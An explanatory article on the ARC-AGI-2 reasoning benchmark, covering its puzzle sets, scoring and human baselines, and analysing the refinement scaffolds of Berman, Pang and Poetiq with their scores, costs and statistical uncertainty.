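# Refinement and program-search systems on ARC-AGI-2

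## What does ARC-AGI-2 test, and what does a verified score mean?

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of input and output grids. The solver must infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new input grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the benchmark in March 2025. It succeeds ARC-AGI-1, a set of similar puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. When ARC-AGI-2 was released, public AI systems scored in the low single digits.

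By the end of 2025, the best ARC-AGI-2 scores came from small teams using other companies' language models. Jeremy Berman, Eric Pang and the company Poetiq each wrapped an existing base model in a scaffold, meaning code and prompts that control what the model is asked, check its answers and query it again. Their results raised the question of whether scaffolds, rather than new models, would close the gap to human performance, as Poetiq in particular held. The answer depends on what an ARC-AGI-2 score measures.

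### The puzzles

Grids range from a single cell to 30 rows of 30, and each cell holds one of ten colours, which a language model receives as the digits 0 to 9. Most puzzles have about three example pairs and one or two test inputs. The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and then fills in every cell. Under the scoring rule in the official data repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, and a puzzle with two test inputs counts only if the solver gets both right. People and machines both have two attempts at each test input. ARC Prize (2025), in the post that launched the benchmark, explained that the second attempt is there because some puzzles were deliberately designed to have two readings and others may have them by accident.

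ARC-AGI-2 has much the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but ARC-AGI-1 puzzles often needed only a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". This made them vulnerable to brute force, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one fits. According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the entries to a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly in this way. ARC Prize removed every puzzle that those entries had solved and wrote new ones in which several rules interact. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes to the left or the right, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. Some puzzles contain symbols that the solver must interpret, such as coloured rectangles whose holes show which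 colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. Others must be solved step by step, because the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up.

The AI systems of early 2025 handled one global rule well but struggled with these combinations. ARC Prize found that when they were given symbols, they checked for symmetry and mirroring but never treated a symbol as standing for something else. OpenAI's o3 model, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything under 5% as noise. People also slowed down, but much less, taking an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a puzzle.

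### Who runs the test, and on which puzzles

ARC Prize divides the puzzles into four sets, and a score means little until one knows which set it comes from.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see it | Who runs systems on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 1,000 | Anyone | Anyone, to train and develop systems |
| Public evaluation set | 120 | Anyone | Teams, scoring themselves |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 120 | ARC Prize, though the puzzles pass through model providers' servers | ARC Prize, for its leaderboard and for the live standings of its 2025 contest |
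| Private evaluation set | 120 | A few trusted parties | ARC Prize, for the final contest standings |

A verified score is one that ARC Prize itself measured on the semi-private set of puzzles. A score on the public evaluation set is the weakest evidence because those puzzles are online and may have entered a model's training data. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq has noted that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones.

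Under ARC Prize's testing policy, model providers must agree to retain no data, although the foundation concedes that some leakage is possible over time. The foundation runs each system once and spends at most $10,000 on the run, or about $83 a puzzle. A base model receives the puzzle and returns a grid without code execution, web search or a scaffold. Outside teams may submit scaffolds that call commercial models, as long as the scaffold code is open source and finishes within 12 hours. The foundation accepts the result only if the public and semi-private scores are within three percentage points of each other.

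ARC Prize reports each score with a cost per task, which is the average price, at retail rates, of the model calls a system makes on one puzzle. It includes cost because unlimited search would eventually solve any of these puzzles, and it does not regard exhaustive search as intelligence. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of o3 had scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000, so gaining the last 12 points cost a hundred times as much per puzzle.

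The foundation also runs a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, but the contest scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. In 2025 each entry had four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and 12 hours to work through 240 puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) valued this computing at roughly $50, and its rules forbade internet access, so entries could not call commercial models. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle. When ARC Prize (2025) reviewed the year in December, the best verified commercial model stood at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle and Poetiq's scaffold at 54% for about $30. NVARC's score therefore shows what a small, self-contained system could do on a tiny budget, not the best that AI could do on these puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, with a top score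 of 91.25%.

### How well do people do?

ARC Prize's launch post gave a human panel a score of 100%, which means that for every puzzle, at least two people found the answer within two attempts. No individual scored 100%. The post put the average participant's score at 60%, a figure that the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) and others have repeated.

Other human averages are also cited. The study tested 407 members of the public in a San Diego conference room, and *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the average test-taker solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted. It also reports that 75% of people solved the average test grid, a more lenient measure because a puzzle can contain several grids. For the semi-private set, which is used for verified scores, an outside analysis puts the average at 53% or lower, dividing the roughly 4.8 people who solved the average puzzle by the nine or ten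 who tried it.

The study's design pushes these averages in both directions. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle on top of a fee of $115 to $150, so they had a reason to skip hard puzzles, and the study counted any puzzle they viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. This lowers the average. ARC Prize also discarded candidate puzzles that fewer than two people could solve, which raises it. A system at 54% is somewhere near the average participant and far below the panel, so a claim that AI has "passed humans" on ARC-AGI-2 is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two is the comparison.

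### The refinement loop

All three scaffolds rely on a refinement loop, a cycle of proposing a solution, testing it and using the errors to revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into exploration, in which the model generates many candidate programs, and verification, in which the scaffold checks them and produces feedback. A candidate program is a proposed rule for one puzzle, written in Python or plain English.

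An invented puzzle, far easier than a real one, shows the mechanism. Zero is an empty cell and the other digits are colours.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test

Input     2 2 0      0 0 2      3 0 4      5 0 0
          0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 4      0 0 0
          0 0 1      3 3 0      0 0 4      0 1 1

Output    2 2 0      0 0 0      0 0 4        ?
          0 0 0      0 0 0      0 0 4
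          0 0 0      3 3 0      0 0 4
```

The intended rule is to keep the larger shape and erase the smaller. Suppose the base model first proposes two candidate programs, "copy the input unchanged" and "keep the leftmost shape", and later revises the second.

| Candidate program | Example pairs fully solved | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input unchanged | 0 of 3 | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Keep the leftmost shape | 2 of 3 | 23 of 27 (85%) |
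| Revision: keep the shape with the highest colour number | 3 of 3 | 27 of 27 (100%) |

The two measures rank the first two programs in opposite orders. Copying gets most cells right only because most of the grid never changes, and it captures nothing of the rule. So it makes sense to rank programs by fully solved pairs first, and to use the share of correct cells to break ties or judge how close a failure came. With that ordering, the loop keeps "leftmost shape" and sends it back to the model with its errors on the third pair: a stray 3 in the top left corner and an empty right-hand column where the 4s should be. The model searches for a property that picks out the right shape in all three pairs, finds that the surviving shape always has the higher number, and rewrites the program.

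Checking a program doesn't require a human judge, because the example pairs come with their answers. A computer can run a Python program on each example input and compare the result with the known output cell by cell. If the program is written in English, a model must first carry out the instructions, and then the computer can compare the results in the same way. The loop depends on this check, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked as easily and exactly.

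But the check covers only the examples. On the test grid, the revised program keeps the lone 5 and erases the pair of 1s, which is wrong. A program that kept the shape with the most cells would have been right, and it also scores perfectly on the examples. A system that found both programs could still solve the puzzle by submitting one output from each in its two attempts, which a system that stopped at the first perfect fit could not do.

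Real models make this mistake. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested several models on ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark in the same format. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, using the colour number as a tie-breaker, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced a wrong test grid. A person would hardly think of it, because people see the colours and not the arbitrary numbers that encode them.

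### Chance and familiarity

With only 120 puzzles, luck moves a score noticeably. A rough approximation, which is not one of ARC Prize's own figures, treats each puzzle as an independent trial with the same chance of success. A system that scores 54% then has a standard error of

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 120) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 45% to 63%. For the difference between two such scores on separate sets of puzzles the standard error rises to about 6.4 points. By this reckoning the foundation's three-point rule is severe: a system equally good at both sets would often break it by bad luck, although matching the sets for difficulty should reduce the spread.

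Comparing two systems on the same puzzles can be more precise than testing them on separate sets, because puzzles that both solve or both fail don't contribute to the difference in scores. If one system solves 15 puzzles that the other misses, and misses 5 that the other solves, the gap on a 120-puzzle set is 8.3 percentage points. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, compared with more than 6 if the systems were tested on separate sets. A scaffold can be compared with its base model alone in this way if both were run on the semi-private set and the results for each puzzle are available.

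Prior exposure is harder to quantify. While verifying Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in the model's reasoning. The prompt contained only arrays of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but 3 is green and 6 is magenta in the benchmark's colour scheme. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

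The evidence strongly suggests that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not that it had seen the semi-private answers, since the colour scheme is public and the training puzzles are meant for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a less direct form of exposure, in which a developer could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process for perhaps millions of puzzles. New puzzles would then resemble ones the model had practised on, and hidden puzzles designed to match the public ones closely, as these are, would be the least protected. ARC Prize believes that this has happened in some form but says it does not know how much it raised scores.

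Beger and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect by replacing the digits with other symbols, which leaves the logic of every puzzle intact. With the new symbols, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in each of two runs. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model learned the usual digit code along with the skill. Some of the drop may come from the symbols being awkward for a language model to read, so it is better taken as a sign that the model depends on the familiar format than as a measure of how much training on ARC data helps.

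This familiarity distorts comparisons between machines and people more than comparisons between a scaffold and its base model. The base model has the same training whether it answers alone or inside a scaffold, so exposure raises both scores. It might not raise them equally, because a scaffold that samples many answers may use more of what the model has learned.

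## How did Berman's and Pang's systems search for solutions?

In September 2025, two scaffolds took the top places on ARC-AGI-2, Jeremy Berman's with a verified score of 29.4% and Eric Pang's with 26.0%. Both used Grok 4, an xAI model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. Grok 4 scored 16.0% without a scaffold, which no other unaided model had beaten at the time. Because both scaffolds used the same model, their scores show what different ways of searching can add to it. Berman's scaffold evolved instructions written in English, while Pang's wrote Python programs and kept a library of them.

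Kellogg (2025) stated in *Bluesky Thread* that Berman combined models from five developers, but Berman's own account mentions only Grok 4. The confusion may come from Berman's code, which can call models from several providers, according to SourcePulse's *arc-lang-public*.

### Berman's first system: evolving Python

Berman had already led the ARC-AGI-1 public leaderboard in December 2024 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. On 100 semi-private puzzles, the model scored 14% alone and 53.6% inside Berman's scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

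*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Berman's method, which borrows from genetic algorithms. The model writes up to 250 Python functions for a puzzle, and the scaffold ranks them by how many example pairs they solve, breaking ties by the number of correct cells. If none solves every pair, the ten best become "parents", and the model receives each parent's errors and writes ten revised versions of it. Two smaller generations follow. The scaffold then submits the outputs of the two best functions that give different answers for the test grid.

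Selecting only the top scorers can discard useful ideas. Suppose that 30 functions solve the first two example pairs and one other function solves only the third. The ten best will all come from the group of 30, so the only function that solves the third pair will be discarded. Berman therefore ran a second track alongside the first, in which one "pooled" prompt combined several parents. For each pair that any function had solved, these parents included at least one that solved it. The two tracks together produced at most 500 functions per puzzle.

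Berman tested whether evolving functions over several generations solved more puzzles than generating them all independently. On 60 training puzzles, with 200 model calls for each, a single generation of 200 functions solved 42 puzzles and four generations of 50 solved 45. Berman took this as support for several generations, but a difference of three puzzles out of 60 could easily be due to chance.

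An earlier system that inspired Berman's provides stronger evidence for revision. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs per puzzle and then about 3,000 revisions of the 12 most promising. The revisions raised the score on 100 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs sampled with the best prompt.

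Yet Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, found almost no benefit from revision. Their system ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Several agents looked for patterns in the examples, and another turned the findings into a Python program. Removing the revision step lowered the score on 400 puzzles by only 0.75 points. Letting the system search for patterns again after a program failed, with a summary of what had gone wrong, raised the score by 9.75 points.

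The two findings may be compatible. Greenblatt noted that GPT-4o constantly made small coding errors, such as being off by one cell, and showing a model its wrong output is a good way to fix those. It helps less when a program correctly implements the wrong rule, because fixing that requires a new idea.

### From Python to English

For ARC-AGI-2, Berman kept the evolutionary design but replaced the Python functions with plain-English instructions. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman argues that the newer puzzles depend too much on context for neat code. In one puzzle, for example, shapes stack to the left or right according to the colour of their outlines. The rule fits in one English sentence, but a Python program must first define what counts as a shape and an outline, and then handle shapes that touch each other.

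The search has three stages, and the scaffold goes on to the next only if no instruction so far has solved every example pair.

| Stage | What Grok 4 receives | Prompts | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial generation | The puzzle | 30 | 30 |
| Individual revision | One of the five best instructions, with its errors | 5 | 5 |
| Pooled revision | The five best instructions together, with their errors | 1 | 5 |
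| Maximum | | 36 | 40 |

To score an instruction, the scaffold calls Grok 4 a second time and presents an example input as if it were the test input. Grok 4 follows the instruction to produce an output grid. The scaffold then ranks the instructions the same way it ranked the Python functions. To revise an instruction, it prompts the model with the grids the instruction produced, the correct grids and a text diagram of the cells that differ.

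This flexibility makes solutions harder to check reliably. A wrong grid shows that a Python program is wrong, but with an English instruction, either the instruction or the model following it may be at fault. If Grok 4 applied a correct instruction properly nine times out of ten, the instruction would pass on three example pairs only 73% of the time (0.9³). The scaffold would needlessly revise it the other 27% of the time. An instruction that passed could also fail on the test grid, because a model has to follow it there too.

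A vague instruction can also pass because the model following it guesses what the writer meant. Since Grok 4 both writes the instructions and carries them out, a blind spot can affect both steps. Berman describes reasoning models that kept describing a plainly asymmetrical object as symmetrical, even after a correction.

Checking also becomes expensive. Running Python on an ordinary processor costs almost nothing, whereas testing 40 instructions on three example pairs each takes 120 more model calls, not counting calls for the test grid.

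Grok 4's reasoning is long, and Berman found that on many puzzles, pooling more than two instructions in a prompt exceeded the model's limit on text length and stalled the response. Even when everything fitted, the extra material sometimes made the reasoning worse. Berman had also argued in 2024 that if a pooled prompt costs twice as much and improves accuracy by only 30%, running the simpler prompt twice may be a better use of the budget. This is presumably why the 2025 system pools instructions only on puzzles where everything else has failed.

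### Pang's program library

Berman's scaffolds start each puzzle from scratch. Pang considered this wasteful because ARC puzzles share basic ideas, so a system that has worked out gravity in one puzzle should not have to rediscover it in the next. In the write-up *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) and its code, Pang combined Berman's approach with one from DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2020.

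DreamCoder starts with a set of basic operations in a special-purpose programming language and alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, a neural network proposes programs for a batch of problems. In the "sleep" phase, DreamCoder looks for fragments that successful programs share. It turns a fragment into a new library function if that makes the library and the programs shorter overall. It also trains the network on problems it has solved and on practice problems it makes by running programs from the library.

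Pang kept DreamCoder's growing library and dropped most of the rest. Grok 4 writes ordinary Python, so nobody has to design a special language for the puzzles. An earlier attempt to apply DreamCoder to ARC needed 77 handmade operations and scored 4.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Pang's system trains no network, and it stores whole programs without extracting the parts they share. ARC Prize calls the result a "program abstraction library", but that name overstates what the library does, since Pang removed DreamCoder's abstraction step. Grok 4 has to identify which part of an old program might be useful.

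For each puzzle the system goes through four steps:

1. It runs every program in the library on the example inputs and records how many pairs each one solves and what share of the cells it gets right.
2. It draws two programs at random, giving better scores a higher chance.
3. It sends Grok 4 the puzzle and the two programs, along with the pairs they failed and the differences between their outputs and the correct ones.
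4. It runs the new programs that Grok 4 writes and adds the best of them to the library.

The first step is practical only because the programs are in Python. Trying 538 programs on three example pairs takes about 1,600 runs, which need almost no compute. If the programs were English instructions, each run would require a call to a model.

For the random draw, the system adds a program's two scores together and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function, a formula that Context7's *ARC-AGI*, an automatic summary of Pang's code, also describes. If sᵢ is the number of pairs that program i solves plus its average share of correct cells, the chance of drawing it is

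P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A program that solves two pairs and gets 90% of the cells right has a score of 2.9 and a weight of about 18. One that solves no pairs and gets 60% of the cells right has a weight of about 1.8. The better program is ten times as likely to be drawn as any single weak one, but a library of 538 may contain hundreds of weak ones. If all the others were as weak as the second program, the good one would be drawn only about 2% of the time. Unless the code rescales the scores, sampling favors good programs less and less as the library grows.

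The library was empty at first. Pang filled it by running the system once through the 1,000 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, attempting one program per puzzle. This produced only 538 programs, because many calls timed out or returned invalid code. The system stores its best program for a puzzle even if that program is wrong, so 538 is not the number of puzzles it solved.

On the semi-private set, the system made two passes and generated five programs per puzzle in each, for a total of ten model calls per puzzle. By the second pass, the library contained the best attempt from the first, so the system could draw that attempt and give it back to Grok 4 with its errors. Pang describes no separate revision stage, so the library was the system's means of revision as well as its store of programs from other puzzles.

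### Did the library help?

Pang chose the settings through trials on 40 random training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with five passes and one program per puzzle in each pass. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did much better than older models. Showing the failed pairs and the output differences improved results significantly. Pang also compared the weighted draw with taking the top-ranked programs, and varied how many programs went into the prompt. The final system used Grok 4, the output differences, the weighted draw and two library programs.

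Forty puzzles are enough to detect a large gap between models, but at a score of around 70% the standard error is about seven points, so the trials could not show which of two similar options was better. The puzzles were also much easier than those in ARC-AGI-2.

None of the trials Pang describes isolates the library's contribution. Ideas carried over between puzzles may explain part of the system's ten-point gain over unaided Grok 4, but the gain could also come from sampling ten programs, checking them on the examples or giving the model error feedback. A useful test would keep the ten calls and the feedback while excluding attempts at other puzzles from the prompt. Pang also experimented with a neural network to pick the most relevant programs and found it promising, but left it out because of the 12-hour limit on the run.

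### Scores and costs

The cost of $8.42 per task in Berman's post is for ARC-AGI-1, though people often repeat it alongside the ARC-AGI-2 score. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total of $3,648 for Berman's verified run, or $30.40 for each of the 120 puzzles. Pang's total of $476 works out to $3.97 per puzzle, which matches the cost per task that Pang reports. The figures for Grok 4 alone come from Pang's results table, which Kellogg transcribed.

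| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| Pang (Python) | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman (English) | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | $30.40 |

Berman's cost rises more steeply than Pang's between the two benchmarks, probably because the scaffold stops early on easy puzzles, and few ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are easy. Pang's figure appears to leave out the seeding run, whose 1,000 calls would have cost about $400 at the same price per call. Pang would need to pay that only once.

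Berman's system scored 3.4 points higher than Pang's, a difference of about four puzzles. Even if Berman's system solved every puzzle that Pang's did and four more, the difference would not be convincing. If the systems were equally good, each puzzle that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and the same system would win all four tosses one time in eight. Any other pattern with the same gap would be weaker evidence.

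Pang's system solved about 12 more puzzles than unaided Grok 4, and Berman's solved four more than Pang's. The 12-puzzle lead is much harder to attribute to chance. Pang's system cost $1.80 more per puzzle than Grok 4, and Berman's cost a further $26 per puzzle, or about $3,200 more across the whole set.

### Was English the better language?

Comparing Berman's score with Pang's doesn't establish that English works better than Python, though Berman's score is sometimes taken as evidence that it does. The gap is too small, and Berman's system spent nearly eight times as much per puzzle. Berman's own improvement from 53.6% to 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't establish it either, because the model changed along with the language, and Grok 4 alone scored 66.7%. The natural control would have been to run the Python version on Grok 4, but Berman's post reports no such run.

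Writing programs in English seems to require a stronger model than writing them in Python. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis says that natural-language programs did not work with models weaker than Grok 4, and that earlier Python systems had not used reasoning models. The results of those earlier systems may therefore understate how well Python works.

Later results count against Berman's view that Python "hits a wall" on ARC-AGI-2. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a score of 95% from evolving code with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the ARC Prize leaderboard, the company Noemon reports 92.5% on public puzzles for a system that refines natural-language instructions with the same model. Because these scores are self-reported and come from different scaffolds, we can't use them to rank Python against natural language, but they show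 that both can express the rules of nearly all the puzzles when the model is strong enough.

### How much cheaper was Pang's system than its predecessors?

Pang presented the system as a large advance in efficiency. On ARC-AGI-1 it needed ten calls and $2.56 per puzzle, compared with 500 calls and $29 for Berman's 2024 system and 8,000 calls and $400 for Greenblatt's. Pang estimated the two older costs by multiplying the number of programs by a similar model's cost per puzzle on the leaderboard, about five or six cents. Pang thought these estimates were probably too low, because the older systems used longer prompts.

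These cost estimates are more likely too high than too low. Berman's limit was 500 functions, and the system stopped early if it found one that solved every pair. Greenblatt requested programs in batches of 16 or 32, so he paid for the long prompt only once per batch. He estimated that the whole project cost around $40,000, including trial and error. The final method ran on 200 puzzles, so that run cost at most about $200 per puzzle.

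The versions that ARC Prize verified must have been even cheaper, because *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set a limit of $10,000 per submission and Berman says the workload was 500 puzzles, which allows at most $20 per puzzle. ARC Prize now lists $2,900 for Berman's 2024 system and $40,000 for Greenblatt's. Divided over the 100 semi-private puzzles, those totals are exactly $29 and $400 per puzzle, so they look like the same estimates rather than independent confirmation.

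Pang's system scored much higher than the older systems and cost about an eighth as much as they would have at $20 per puzzle, but most of that improvement came with the switch to Grok 4. Pang acknowledges that the earlier systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and that Grok 4 without any scaffold beat both systems on ARC-AGI-1 for about a dollar per puzzle. Berman's 2025 system is a fairer comparison because it also used Grok 4. Pang's system cost less than a third as much as Berman's on ARC-AGI-1 and about an eighth as much on ARC-AGI-2, with scores only a few points lower.

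## How did Poetiq raise Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%?

In December 2025, the company Poetiq took the top verified spot on ARC-AGI-2 with a scaffold built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 31% alone and 54% inside the scaffold. Like Pang's system, the scaffold writes Python programs, but it keeps no library. It runs several refinement loops on each puzzle in parallel and chooses its answers by vote.

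### The meta-system and the solver

Poetiq used what it calls a "meta-system" to produce its ARC solver. The meta-system is unpublished software that, by the company's account, designs problem-solving procedures around existing language models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that it does this without training or fine-tuning any model. Poetiq (2025) released the solver's code so that anyone with access to Gemini 3 could repeat its results on the public puzzles.

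The code shows how the solver works but not how Poetiq arrived at it. An engineer could have written the same program by hand, so the solver's score is at best indirect evidence for the meta-system.

The Poetiq system that ARC Prize verified was a refinement of Gemini 3 Pro. TechTalks mistakenly describes the winning entry as a combination of Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Poetiq used together in other results it announced.

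### Eight runs of the same loop

Poetiq calls each parallel run an "expert", but in the settings that Poetiq (2025) published, every expert uses the same model and prompt. The experts differ only because each call has its own random seed and the solver shuffles the order of the example pairs.

Each expert works through a puzzle as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro receives the puzzle and writes a Python program.
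2. The solver tests the program on the example pairs.
3. If the program gets every pair right, the expert stops and returns the program's output for the test grid.
4. If not, the model receives up to five earlier programs, ordered from worst to best, along with their errors, and writes a new one.
5. After ten rounds without a perfect fit, the expert returns the output of its best program.

The published settings allow one, two or eight experts, for a maximum of 10, 20 or 80 programs per puzzle. The experts never see each other's programs, whereas Berman's pooled prompts let the model combine ideas from several lines of search.

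Running many experts helps when a model can find the right rule but not reliably. Suppose one run succeeds on a puzzle 30% of the time. If runs were independent, at least one of two would succeed 51% of the time, and at least one of eight 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). The actual benefit is smaller because runs of the same model make some of the same mistakes. The solver must also pick the right answer from the eight it receives.

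### How the vote works

The solver puts experts in the same group if their programs produce identical test outputs. Groups with at least one program that fits every example pair rank first, ordered by size. A program that fails an example pair still counts toward the size of one of these groups if its test output matches. The remaining groups come next, also ordered by size, with ties broken by the share of correct cells. The solver submits the outputs of the two highest-ranked groups.

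The invented puzzle from earlier shows how this plays out. The intended rule was to keep the larger shape, and the test grid held a lone 5 and a pair of 1s. Suppose that eight experts return these programs:

| Rule in the program | Experts | Fits every example pair? | What remains on the test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shape with the highest colour number | 2 | Yes | The lone 5 |
| Keep the leftmost shape | 1 | No | The lone 5 |
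| Keep the shape with the most cells | 2 | Yes | The pair of 1s |
| Erase the shape whose colour number is one below the other's | 1 | Yes | Both shapes |
| Erase everything | 2 | No | Nothing |

The lone 5 gets three votes, one of them from a program that failed an example pair. The pair of 1s gets two votes, and the grid with both shapes gets one. The empty grid also gets two votes, but it ranks last because neither of the programs that produced it fits the examples. The solver submits the lone 5 first and the pair of 1s second. The second answer is correct, so the solver gets the puzzle right.

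If only two groups had passed, their order would not matter, because the solver would submit both. The vote affects the result when three or more different answers fit the examples, and a chance difference in one expert's output can then decide it. For example, if one of the experts that erased everything had instead copied the input unchanged, its failed program would have added a vote to the grid with both shapes, tying it with the pair of 1s for the second attempt. Poetiq's settings turn off the rule that would break this tie by the number of rounds each expert needed, so the second attempt would go to whichever answer had a passing expert earlier in the list.

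### From the public set to a verified score

Poetiq announced its results from the public puzzles on November 20, 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3. The Decoder reported that the best result beat the average human score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq expected its scores to drop on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but it considered the ARC-AGI-2 sets "more tightly calibrated".

ARC Prize published its verification on December 5. The verified score of 54% was at least six points below the best public result, more than the three-point gap ARC Prize's policy allows. The public score may have come from a different configuration, or ARC Prize may have applied the rule loosely. Either way, the difference between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of how much harder the hidden puzzles were for the solver.

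ARC Prize listed the result in a new leaderboard category, "Model Refinements", for scaffolds around commercial models. The table compares Poetiq's system with the two Google systems. The last column is the cost per task multiplied by 120 puzzles.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Cost of 120 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | $97 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $9,259 |
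| Poetiq's solver on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | $3,668 |

### Half the cost, or 38 times the cost?

Poetiq presented the verified score as a new record "at Half the Cost" of the previous record holder, Deep Think, a Google system that reasons at much greater length than Gemini 3 Pro. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) and Deep Think used 138,000 (ARC Prize, 2025). Poetiq's solver cost about 40% as much as Deep Think, which is less than the half it claimed, but about 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, the model it was built on.

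Deep Think was the natural comparison for someone who wanted the highest score available in December 2025, but its price is less certain than it looks. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe one unreleased model's cost as a provisional estimate based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, and that model is probably Deep Think.

Poetiq's scaffold added 23 percentage points to the score of Gemini 3 Pro alone, or about 28 puzzles, for an extra $3,571. That is nearly $130 for each additional puzzle solved. Berman's scaffold cost $30.40 per puzzle attempted, almost the same as Poetiq's, and added 13 points to Grok 4, but the base models differ too much for this to show that Poetiq's design is better.

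Luck can't plausibly explain a 23-point gain on 120 puzzles. The nine-point lead over Deep Think is less certain, since it amounts to about 11 puzzles. If the two systems had different results on 40 puzzles, the standard error of the gap would be about five points, and the lead would be less than two standard errors.

The two Gemini 3 Pro scores also don't show which part of the solver caused the improvement. The solver let the model run Python, see its errors and make several fresh starts, which it couldn't do in the unaided test. Comparing a run with eight experts and one round each to a run with one expert and ten rounds would help separate the effect of repeated tries from that of revision.

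Poetiq reported that the same method worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reaching accuracy close to the Gemini version's at a cost of about $60 per task. ARC Prize repeated these figures but attributed them to Poetiq, so they are not verified. Opus 4.5 alone had a verified score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task. If Poetiq's figures are right, the scaffold made Opus 4.5 much more accurate but cost about 27 times as much per task.

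### Three claims from the launch

At launch, Poetiq made three claims about how the solver was created and how efficiently it runs. ARC Prize verified the score and the cost, but not these claims.

Poetiq said that its meta-system had finished adapting the solver before Gemini 3 came out. The timing matters because a solver tuned to Gemini 3 might do worse on other models. The dates in the code partly support the claim. The file that runs the experts and counts the votes dates from October 30, 2025, almost three weeks before the model's release. The settings file dates from November 20, but Poetiq would have had to edit it anyway to name the new model. However, these dates come from the programmer's own computer and cannot show what the meta-system did or when.

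The company also said that its system was never exposed to any ARC-AGI-2 problems during adaptation. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the meta-system or a record of its training. The claim also covers only Poetiq's part of the system. The Decoder pointed out that the underlying models may have been trained on such puzzles, and ARC Prize found signs of ARC data in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The claim also doesn't rule out adaptation on ARC-AGI-1, which supplied some of ARC-AGI-2's public training puzzles.

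Poetiq said that on ARC-AGI-1 its system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, and TechTalks repeated this misleading claim in an account of the ARC-AGI-2 record. The claim can't be true of the two-expert or eight-expert configurations on either benchmark, because every expert must call the model at least once. Only the single-expert version could average fewer than two requests, and only if it usually succeeded on its first program.

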